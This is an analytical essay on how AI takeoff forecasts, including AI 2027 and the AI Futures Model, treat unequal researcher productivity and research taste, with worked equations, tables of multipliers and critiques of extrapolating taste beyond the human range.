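# Unequal researcher productivity and research taste in AI takeoff forecasts

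## What takeoff forecasts assume about human researchers

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest part of the world's intellectual work to doing all of it, and then surpass what people can do. Forecasters mostly want to know how long it would last. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured it as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His Full Takeoff Model, an economic growth model that includes AI, gave a median of 3.6 years, according to its online documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. That median covers only the simulations in which AI reaches full automation before 2100.

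Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI research goes. AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power ("compute" for short) and partly because researchers find better methods, which is called software progress. The common measure of software progress is the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard. If new methods reach that standard with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that software efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Estimates of the yearly rate vary widely. Those they collect include a threefold gain per year for the first stage of training alone and a tenfold gain for the whole process, while *What if automating AI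 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling roughly every 4.5 months, or about a sixfold gain per year.

Most takeoff models track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a laboratory trains with four times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute is twelve times as large.

Finding better methods also takes compute. Researchers test an idea by using it to train a system, often a small one, and a laboratory has a limited number of chips for these tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that this experiment compute made up 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the other 10% going to the final training runs of its models.

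People still run AI research, and a company can hire only so many of them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if an AI could do the research, a company could run many copies in parallel and around the clock, for as long as it had the compute. Better software would make the copies better researchers, and they would then find further software improvements. Chan and colleagues worry most that AI might then help people build weapons of mass destruction before there are defences against them, and that governments, which already take years to understand a new technology, would have less time to respond.

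### The law of motion

Whether that loop speeds up or dies away depends on an equation that AI forecasters borrowed from the economics of ordinary technology, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. For AI software it reads:

dS/dt = θ · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort. The constant θ converts effort into progress, so its value depends on the units of R. The exponent λ is the return to adding effort at a given moment. When λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, the gain is smaller, for instance because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is how much harder progress becomes as software improves.

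Dividing both sides by S gives its growth rate, θ · R^λ · S^(−β). If β is above zero, a team of constant size makes smaller percentage gains every year. For the growth rate to stay steady, the team's effort has to grow fast enough that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. So one can estimate the ratio λ/β, the return to research, without knowing either exponent, by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of 1 this way, taking both software efficiency and research inputs to have tripled each year.

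If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to S while the number of chips stays fixed, the growth rate varies with S^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates by itself if λ is larger than β. If the two are equal, which is a return of exactly 1, growth neither speeds up nor slows down. The formula doesn't specify what a unit of research effort is, and its definition varies considerably between models.

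### How three models count researchers

Davidson's model contains three production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard formula that combines several inputs and has a parameter for how easily one can replace another. The inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity factor. Labour is a single quantity, L, which is set outside the model and grows with population.

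Davidson does make the work uneven. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of a later model, summarises his method, he splits research into many tasks and lets AI take them over bit by bit as effective compute grows. But the workers are all alike. None of the listed inputs marks one researcher as better than another, and two thousand researchers are simply twice one thousand. (The model's dates have aged more visibly than its labour term. The documentation gives 2045 as the median for AI that can do all cognitive work; with newer data on compute and algorithms, according to the same announcement, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.)

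*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model from a research institute that studies trends in AI, has no separate term for human researchers. It uses the same law of motion, with φ in place of β, but replaces research effort with total research investment in dollars. Epoch AI says this is simpler because modellers don't have to track human and AI labour separately, and that it makes more sense as machines take over more of the work. A user who thinks human researchers are the bottleneck can lower λ.

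GATE therefore treats all research dollars as identical, rather than all researchers. If companies paid researchers exactly in proportion to their output, a research budget would count someone earning ten times the usual salary as ten people, and the data would already reflect the inequality. If pay isn't proportional to output, the budget measures neither the number of researchers nor their ability. *GATE* lists seven limitations, including the missing role of training data and the crude treatment of the job market, but differences between researchers are not among them.

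Cunningham and his eight co-authors, writing in September 2026, start with a single category, "R&D labor". They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one total, whose growth is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. They measure the human input by headcount, which grew two- to threefold a year at the leading companies. This treats people as interchangeable, and it counts all employees, not just those who do research. The economists ask companies to publish staff numbers split by seniority and by researchers versus engineers, so that modellers could treat these groups as separate inputs. They also list research taste among the things they have yet to model.

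Their calibration shows where such differences could matter. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability. If the return to research is 1, the feedback sustains itself when each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The economists estimated the actual gain from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

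In a short note, two of them at METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model. The gap between a competent researcher and an excellent one would also enter the model at this link. An engineer who gets four times as much code written does not necessarily have four times as many good ideas.

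### The case for counting heads

The modellers have a decent defence, starting with the lack of data. The companies publish little about their staff. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside bodies start tracking even researcher headcount, and data on how ability varies among researchers is much further off.

There is also an algebraic argument for counting researchers without measuring their ability. Suppose a company has N researchers with average ability q, and its research effort is the sum of theirs, so R = qN. In the law of motion, R^λ becomes q^λ · N^λ. If q stays constant, q^λ can be absorbed into θ, and effort grows at the same rate as headcount. So however unequal the researchers are, headcount gives the right growth rate if the mix of strong and weak stays the same as the company grows. The ratio λ/β doesn't include q, so better researchers would speed up progress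 without changing whether it is self-reinforcing. The simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has the same property.

The weak point is the assumption that the mix of researcher ability stays fixed. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two thirds of them are new by the end, and the newcomers may be better or worse than the existing staff. AI could change the mix far more. If a company's AI equalled its best researcher, the company could run thousands of copies of it, and q would jump from the average researcher's level to the best researcher's. The value of that jump depends on how much better the best researchers are than the average, and on what they are better at.

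### Research taste and implementation

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from results. Implementation is the work of carrying the experiments out. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Ranking ideas and interpreting results are mostly taste. Writing code, collecting data and monitoring training runs are implementation, and designing experiments takes some of both. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, and its successor, the AI Futures Model, are the main forecasts that include a separate term for taste.

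The distinction between choosing experiments well and writing code quickly matters because experiment compute is scarce. Suppose a laboratory's chips allow 100 experiments a month. Two in a hundred of one researcher's experiments lead to an improvement, compared with six in a hundred of a colleague's. If both learn to write code twice as fast, the chips still allow only 100 experiments, and the colleague still produces three times as many improvements. The median-to-top gap is how many times more progress the best researcher makes than the median one with the same compute.

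### How unequal researchers could be

The size of the gap depends on how ability is distributed across people. In a normal distribution, such as that of human height, many small influences add up and extreme values are very rare. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output is normally distributed, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies output by a fixed factor. In a power law, the share of people above a level x is proportional to x^(−α), so each doubling of x cuts that share by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few people can account for a large share of the total.

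A made-up example shows how much hangs on the choice. Take a large research staff and set the median researcher's output at 1.

| Distribution of output | Researcher at the top 1 in 100 | Researcher at the top 1 in 1,000 | Share of all output from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5% |
| Lognormal, factor 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| Lognormal, factor 3 | 13 | 30 | 11% |
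| Power law, α = 1.5 | 14 | 63 | 22% |

For a lognormal, the share of the top 1% is Φ(σ − 2.33), where σ is the natural logarithm of the factor and Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z. With a factor of 1.2, the top 1% of the staff produce 1.6% of the output, little more than their share of the headcount, and the distribution is hard to tell from a bell curve. Statisticians formally class every lognormal as heavy-tailed, so how much of the output comes from the top researchers has to be judged from the factor rather than the label.

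The table's two most unequal cases, a lognormal and a power law, nearly agree about the researcher at one in 100 but differ by a factor of two at one in 1,000. At one in 100,000, the output would be about 110 under the lognormal and nearly 1,400 under the power law. Data on ordinary good researchers can therefore fit both curves and still be almost no help in estimating the output of the very best.

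It is unclear whether a takeoff model should represent unequal productivity or whether a constant like θ can safely absorb it. It is also unclear whether pay is evidence of how unequal researchers are. In 2025, AI companies offered a handful of researchers nine-figure pay packages. Cunningham and colleagues already treat spending as evidence of what each input contributes, because a company that minimises its costs spends on inputs in proportion to their contributions, and even a company that falls short of this reveals what it believes they contribute. If the same reasoning holds for individual people, the offers measure the productivity gap directly, though noisily. They may be very weak evidence of it, however, if companies were paying for something other than research output.

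## How AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model use research taste

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain hands its research over to AI systems during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they expected the change to be so fast. Their median estimate was that it would take about one year to get from AI that can do all of OpenBrain's coding to AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They assumed the company gets no extra chips during that year, so all the progress has to come from better software.

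The AI Futures Project, the research group where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work, published AI 2027. In December 2025, the group released the AI Futures Model to replace the AI 2027 forecast. Both use the gap between median and best human researchers to estimate what AI researchers better than any human could achieve.

### AI 2027's milestones

Two of the forecast's four milestones are the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An SC does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, and a SAR does the whole research job as well as the company's best researcher. For either milestone, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers using 5% of its compute, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best human.

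A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that gap as a ratio, so if the best researcher is three times as good as the median, a SIAR is nine times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) meets a similar standard on all cognitive tasks.

For each step in AI capability, AI 2027 estimates how long humans alone would need with a fixed staff and fixed hardware. It also estimates the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. The calendar time is roughly the human time divided by the multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

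| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Median calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 years |
| SAR | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | – |

These medians are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95-year median runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The group also consulted three professional forecasters, who expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take a year, about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

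### From 5x to 25x

A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland list several gains. The company could put all its chips on its most urgent project (1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2x to 2x) and design more elaborate tests (1.1x to 1.5x). They also apply a small reduction because identical copies share blind spots. Multiplied together, these factors give an overall speedup of 5.8x, which they round down to 5x. Human scientists still choose the experiments at this stage because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the coder's own taste to be only about that of a researcher at the company's 25th percentile.

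The SAR's 25x comes from four steps:

- **Speed, 7x.** If everyone works 30 times faster, each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of their own working time. From informal polls, the authors guess that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their usual pace. They extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8x, which hardly matters next to the other guesses.)
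- **Parallel labour, 3x.** Thirty times as many researchers can watch experiments more closely and think harder about each one, but they share the same chips.
- **Quality, 2.5x.** In a survey of eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company of people as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of median people. Real companies already employ some of their best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this gives them half the benefit in log terms, which leaves the square root of 6.25.
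- **Lost diversity, about 0.5x.** Copies of one AI may all miss the same things. The authors call their range of roughly 0.25 to 0.95 a wild guess.

Multiplied together, these give 26x. A second estimate starts from interviews in which five people who had worked at frontier companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times faster. On average, they estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get the speedup for software progress alone, then multiply by the same 2.5 for quality, which gives 24x. They were surprised that the two estimates were so close. Both methods also give about 10x without the shared 2.5, but any error in the 2.5 would change both results by the same proportion.

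They also tried listing the SAR's advantages one by one, as they had for the coder, and got 417x, which they dropped because it felt too high. They admit that this is a problem for the 5x estimate, which rests on the same method. The same problem appeared in the interviews. When the five people estimated each source of speedup separately, their answers multiplied to about 14x, nearly three times the overall speedup they gave when asked directly.

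### Squaring the taste gap

Beyond the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect engineering to stop being the bottleneck, so they switch from the overall gap of 6.25 to the survey's figure for taste alone, 3.25. A SIAR is two of these gaps above the best human. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10.6, which they round to 10 and multiply by the SAR's 25 to get a multiplier of 250. Squaring 6.25 instead would have given nearly 1,000. For ASI they multiply by another eight, which they lowered from a calculated value of about 18.

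Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the taste gap to the whole multiplier because of how they answer a common objection based on Amdahl's law: if a tenth of researchers' time goes to work that AI can't speed up, AI can never speed up research by more than ten times. They reply that better choices avoid this limit, because a researcher who picks experiments worth twice as much doubles the rate of progress even if every experiment takes as long as before. The reply is sound if better experiments exist and someone can recognise them in advance.

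If g is the taste gap, the SIAR's multiplier is 25 · g². But g also affects the SAR's 25x, because the 2.5 for quality includes taste. If the engineering part of the gap stays the same, the SAR's multiplier scales with g^0.5 and the SIAR's with g^2.5. The table shows both versions.

| Taste gap g | SIAR multiplier, SAR fixed at 25x | SIAR multiplier, SAR varying with g | Months from SAR to SIAR, SAR fixed at 25x |
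|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56 | 38 | 6.2 |
| 3.25 | 264 | 264 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 4,400 | 2.0 |

The last column assumes, as the forecast does, that the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. The time in years is (19/25) · (1 − 1/g²) / ln(g²), and the same method reproduces the published 0.3 and 0.16 years. Increasing the gap from 1.5 to 10 raises the final multiplier 44-fold but shortens the step only threefold, because much of the step passes before the multiplier has risen far above 25.

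The step from SIAR to ASI is more sensitive to the gap, because the AI starts it with whatever multiplier the SIAR has. If the multiplier still rises eightfold on the way to ASI, the 95 human years take about eight and a half months with a gap of 1.5, just under two months with 3.25, and six days with 10. The path from SAR to ASI would take about 15 months with the smallest gap, compared with five months in AI 2027's forecast. That is still very fast by ordinary standards, so most of the speed in AI 2027 doesn't come from the taste gap.

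The gap matters more for whether AI progress speeds up further progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that research has taken 10 years of effort at 2025's pace by the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher, and that humans would need 5 more years to build a SAR, which would multiply total effort by 1.5. The SIAR is two more jumps of the same size away, so the total has to grow by 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 human years.

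In their main example, that first 50% increase in effort makes the AI about five times as productive, so each doubling of effort gives about four doublings of productivity. They call the number of productivity doublings per doubling of effort r. It plays the same role as the return to research, so progress accelerates by itself when r is above 1. They note that Davidson had lowered his own estimate to 1.2. Under their assumptions, r equals ln(gap)/ln(1.5), so it would be 2.9 with a gap of 3.25 and 1 with a gap of 1.5. If the gap were below 1.5, with the same guess of five years, the explosion would no longer sustain itself.

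### Is there room above the best humans?

Squaring the gap assumes that taste can far exceed the best human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that choosing experiments better could eventually make AI at least 1,000 times as productive as top researchers. They argue that human research taste appears to be heavy-tailed and that the tail shows no sign of levelling off. They also draw an analogy to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. They suggest that, similarly, the best taste possible for a human could be about as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary peers. They label this highly speculative.

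The evidence that research taste has no upper limit is weak. Eight people compared the best researcher with the median one. The best member of any unequal group is above the median, with or without a limit, and a ratio between two points can't show whether taste levels off near the top.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also imagine a thousand or a million Earths and guess that the best researcher among them would have about ten times the taste of today's best. If today's best researcher is one in 1,000 and has 3.25 times the median taste, a lognormal through that point implies that the best of a thousand times as many researchers would be about 1.9 times as good as today's best, and the best of a million times as many would be 3 times as good. A power law through the same point gives 3.7 times and 14 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of ten therefore needs something like a power law, although they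 assume a lognormal elsewhere in the same forecast.

The Lindy analogy fits a pyramid better than it fits the human maximum for research taste. Someone who comes across a pyramid has no reason to think they are near the beginning or the end of its life. Evolution set the human maximum under limits such as skull size and the energy a brain can use, so it is not a random point between zero taste and perfect taste.

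The meaning of "as far again" also depends on the starting point. The best OpenBrain researcher has about 3 times the research taste of the median OpenBrain researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, so the best OpenBrain researcher would have 10 to 33 times the taste of the worldwide median.

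A better argument is that AI systems can be larger than brains and that designers can change the systems' learning algorithms. Such differences can matter a great deal, as they do in chess. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best programs. But a chess program can test its ideas with almost no resources, whereas AI researchers need scarce chips to test theirs.

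Success rates also limit how much an AI can gain by choosing experiments well. Suppose 6% of the best researcher's experiments lead to an improvement. Perfect choice would raise this to 100%, a gain of about 17x. To reach 1,000x, the AI would also have to find improvements about 60 times as valuable per unit of compute. That may be possible, since a few ideas in AI have been worth far more than the rest, but it requires that such ideas exist. AI can probably surpass the best human taste, but how far is a guess, and a factor of 10 is much easier to defend than a factor of 1,000.

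### The AI Futures Model's equations

The AI Futures Model simulates the whole company instead of using guessed multipliers. Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times faster or more numerous than them.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* after an hour's conversation with two of the model's builders. The one that brings in taste is:

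R = T · X

X is experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. T is the company's research taste. Research effort, R, is the product of X and T, and it drives software efficiency S through the law of motion, with θ and λ both set to 1. Effective compute rises with S, and AI taste rises with effective compute.

Throughput is a CES function in which coding labour and compute are slight complements, so even unlimited coding labour can raise it only to a ceiling. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about AI 2027, Lifland recalled that this ceiling was around 15x, though Kwa gives the builders' 90% interval as 2x to 201x. Taste has no such bottleneck because it multiplies throughput directly, so Lifland expects a very fast takeoff, if there is one, to come mostly from taste.

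The model assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, with a value of 1 at the median and 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile. It places an AI's taste on the same scale and raises it by a fixed number of standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute. The AI replaces the humans it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average over all who remain. Company taste therefore rises slowly while the AI is replacing the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

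The 99.9th percentile of a normal distribution is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation adds ln(3.7)/3.09 = 0.42 to the logarithm of taste, which multiplies taste by about 1.5.

This distribution is mild. A researcher at the 99th percentile has 2.7 times the median taste, and the top 1% of researchers hold 2.9% of all the taste. In the earlier example with a factor of 3, those figures were 13 times and 11%. If the best researcher is about one in 1,000, AI 2027's gap of 3.25 implies nearly the same spread as the AI Futures Model, so the tail that AI 2027 called heavy was no heavier than the newer model's. The modellers get the large numbers in both forecasts only by extending this curve far above the human range.

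### When taste alone is enough

In a taste-only singularity, progress keeps accelerating because AI research taste improves, even without further gains from coding or compute. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its taste rises with software efficiency as T ∝ S^m. If throughput is constant, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress then accelerates if m > β, meaning that better software improves taste faster than it makes further progress harder.

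By the same equations, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and there is no taste-only singularity. In AI 2027, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. But Lifland's parameters are very uncertain. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

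Without a taste-only singularity, takeoff can still be quick, because the company keeps adding chips and its coding keeps improving. According to Kwa, the median simulation takes five years to go from automated coder to ASI. Lifland expected this to take two years, and Kokotajlo one and a half. Lifland expected a faster takeoff partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

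The value of m combines an estimate of the spread in taste among human researchers, which comes mostly from surveys, with an estimate of how fast AI moves up through that spread as it improves. With a factor of 1.5 per standard deviation, an m of 0.248 means that AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations of taste for every tenfold rise in software efficiency. It would have to gain about 1.7 to reach the threshold for a taste-only singularity. The median case would also have a taste-only singularity if the human spread were wider, with the 99.9th-percentile researcher having 5.3 times the median taste rather than 3.7, and AI still gained standard deviations at the same rate. Both 3.7 and 5.3 are plausible answers to a survey question, so the spread isn't known precisely enough to determine whether the model's central forecast has a singularity.

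The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change since AI 2027 to its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The group based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other fields. This is better than inferring the rate from a guess about human years, but it may overestimate how fast AI's taste improves. The fields with AI and human scores to compare are those where people can score the work, and such work is also easier to train AI on. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves argued in 2025 that choosing experiments is harder to automate than coding because it is harder to evaluate. Lifland told AXRP that almost no public research had measured how fast AI's taste improves as models become more capable.

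### Nine standard deviations

Kwa questioned whether the human curve still holds that far up, writing that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could really find research ideas 50 times as good. The figure of 50 is about 3.7 cubed, where 3.7 is the multiplier for the 99.9th percentile, rounded to three standard deviations above the median.

The AI Futures Model places one of its milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), about nine standard deviations above the median human in research taste. If the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is three times as far up, at 9.3. In a normal distribution, only about one person in nine billion billion is at least nine standard deviations above the median, so human data will never cover that range. AI 2027 made the same extrapolation when it squared 3.25. The AI Futures Model squares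 3.7, which would give a SIAR about 14 times the best human's taste if gains in taste did not slow at higher levels.

Lifland replied that the model includes limits to taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the second point. In their answers, the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two was 1.01 if the answers referred to 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they referred to 100. Lifland warned that the results should be treated with great caution because the survey was so small.

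Even if the survey is right, it only shows that the curve is roughly straight up to the best human. The SIAR is another six standard deviations above the best human, about twice the distance from the median researcher to the best. The limits would bend the curve somewhere, but the modellers can't learn where from human data, so they have to choose the ceiling by judgement, much as they did in AI 2027.

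At 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, going from the best human to a SIAR takes about a 40,000-fold increase, or more once the limits take effect. Modellers disagree about whether software alone could provide that increase. By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's model allows a factor of a trillion. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the GATE cap far too low. If it were right, the company would need more chips to get to a SIAR, however much better taste sped up progress.

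### Taste that goes out of date

Oly Sourbut, another commenter on the announcement, objected to treating taste as a general ability that comes with more capable AI. In his view, taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative. Researchers learn these rules from their own or other people's experiments. The rules accumulate, but they lose value as the field moves on, because those learned from small models and old methods work less well on new ones. An AI could get a head start by reading every textbook and interviewing every expert, but this would be a one-time gain, and Sourbut wasn't sure how large.

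Sourbut gave no equations, but a simple version shows what is at stake. Suppose that an AI gains taste in proportion to its experiment throughput and to how much it learns from each experiment, and loses taste in proportion to how fast software is progressing. When gains and losses balance, faster progress means less taste:

T = e · X / (d · g)

Here e is how much the AI learns per experiment, d is how quickly taste goes out of date, and g is the growth rate of software efficiency, S. If e and X are constant, substituting this into the law of motion makes the growth rate proportional to S^(−β/2), so progress slows and a taste-only singularity can't happen. If e rises with software efficiency as S^n, the growth rate is proportional to S^((n−β)/2), and progress accelerates when n is larger than β.

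So the condition has the same form as before, with learning per experiment in place of taste. AI might well improve at that, although current systems generally need far more examples than people do. If Sourbut is right, an explosion could still happen, but forecasters should measure something different. A test of how well an AI picks experiments today would be weak evidence about a takeoff unless the AI could keep that skill as the field changed quickly.

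Kwa raised a different doubt, that coding and taste may be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate them, so it requires fewer guesses. But METR uses the model only to forecast when AI will automate research, not what happens afterwards. It notes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development many times more efficient. Forecasting that later period is hard without a separate taste term.

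### The 2026 update

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts for the automated coder in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update gives four main reasons. The group switched to a new version of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of coding task that an AI can complete, and added results from newer models. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one.

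All four reasons concern coding, where new measurements come out regularly, and none of them is a change to a taste parameter. The forecasters now expect AI to reach the stage where taste matters about a year and a half sooner, but the update adds no evidence on how widely researchers vary or how quickly AI moves from the bottom of that range to the top.

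## When unequal researchers change a forecast

If the best AI researchers turned out to be a hundred times as productive as the median, rather than three or four times, the history of AI progress would be the same, but fewer people would have done more of the work. Forecasters fit their models to the measured rate of progress, so leaving out inequality doesn't make their forecasts less accurate as long as the mix of researchers stays the same.

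Differences in ability between researchers start to affect a forecast when AI changes the mix of researchers, either by copying the best one or by taking over the weaker ones' work first. Modellers also use these differences to guess how much an AI better than any human would add. To calculate the effect, a model needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the abilities of many researchers into the output of one laboratory.

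### Copying the best researcher

The AI Futures Model uses the average of researchers' taste as the laboratory's taste. It assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of taste, σ, is 0.42. The mean is therefore e^(σ²/2), or 1.09. If AI raised everyone to 3.7, the laboratory's taste would rise by a factor of 3.7/1.09, or about 3.4. With coding and compute unchanged, a year of software progress would then take about three and a half months.

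If instead the researcher at 3.7 already chooses every experiment and colleagues only carry them out, the laboratory's taste is 3.7 before any AI arrives. AI copies of that researcher could still code faster, but they wouldn't improve the laboratory's taste.

A wider spread in taste makes the two rules' results differ more. With a σ of 1.0, the researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 22 times the median taste, and the average is 1.65 times the median. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile then gives a gain of about 13x under the averaging rule, but still no gain if the best researcher directs everything.

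Real laboratories are somewhere in between. If the best researcher directs a share s of the experiments, and the rest of the staff choose the others with average taste, the gain from copying is:

T_best / (s · T_best + (1 − s) · T_average)

| Share of experiments the best researcher already directs | Gain with σ = 0.42 | Gain with σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond an equal share | 3.4x | 13x |
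| 10% | 2.7x | 6.0x |
| 25% | 2.1x | 3.3x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 1.9x |
| 100% | 1x | 1x |

However unequal the researchers are, copying the best one can multiply a laboratory's taste by at most 1/s, where s is the share of experiments that researcher already directs. If the best researcher directs half the experiments, copying them at most doubles the laboratory's taste. So the larger the share a laboratory's best researchers already direct, the less it gains by copying them, and the less the spread in taste matters. Widening that spread from a σ of 0.42 to 1.0 nearly quadruples the gain if the laboratory's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, but raises it by only a fifth if the best researcher directs half the work.

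In a comment on the AI Futures Model, Kwa objected to its averaging rule, under which the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of a laboratory's taste. He thought they probably add more because they can set research directions. Lifland replied that the team had meant to replace the average but hadn't got to it in time. He thought a faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track how much experiment compute each human and AI gets. The model also doesn't really represent how human and AI taste might complement each other.

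Kwa's point implies that top researchers are more important to today's laboratories, but that copying them is less valuable. If they set the research directions, the measured rate of progress already includes much of what they can contribute.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would get insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with the same two insights. But a sensible laboratory would let its superstar choose all ten experiments. A second superstar with the same judgement would then add nothing, so a laboratory would gain most from an AI superstar if it had never had a human one.

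Even so, one person can't direct everything at a company with hundreds of researchers. A few leaders may decide which large training runs to attempt, while everyone else makes thousands of smaller choices that no leader has time to check. An AI with the leader's taste could make all of those choices. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a real company already gets half the benefit of its best people, in log terms, which implies that those people direct a moderate share of the work. If the best researcher is one in 1,000 and productivity is lognormal, the formula gives their 2.5x for quality when that researcher directs about a quarter of the work.

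### Replacing the weaker researchers first

The aggregation rule also affects when the gain arrives. Suppose the AI Futures lognormal holds and AI fills the job of every researcher it surpasses. Under averaging, an AI at the 25th percentile of human taste raises the laboratory's taste by 4%, and one at the median raises it by 12%. The gain is 61% at the 90th percentile and about 2.5x at the 99th. The taste of an AI as good as the median researcher would therefore barely change the pace of research. If instead the best human already directs everything, AI taste adds nothing until it exceeds that person's.

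Once AI's taste exceeds the best human's, AI makes all the choices under both rules, and doubling its taste doubles the laboratory's. An AI with 14 times the best human's taste would give the laboratory 47 times its present taste if averaging describes it today, and 14 times if its best researcher already directs everything. The two results still differ by the original factor of 3.4. That factor doesn't affect whether a taste-only singularity happens, because that depends on how fast taste improves and not on where it starts.

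The human spread does affect that rate, so the extrapolation above the human range matters more than the copying.

### Converting quality into headcount

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate progress after AI has taken over all of a company's research. They start by replacing each researcher with 30 AIs that are as capable as that researcher but think 30 times faster. This keeps the mix of ability the same, so inequality between researchers doesn't affect the initial speedup.

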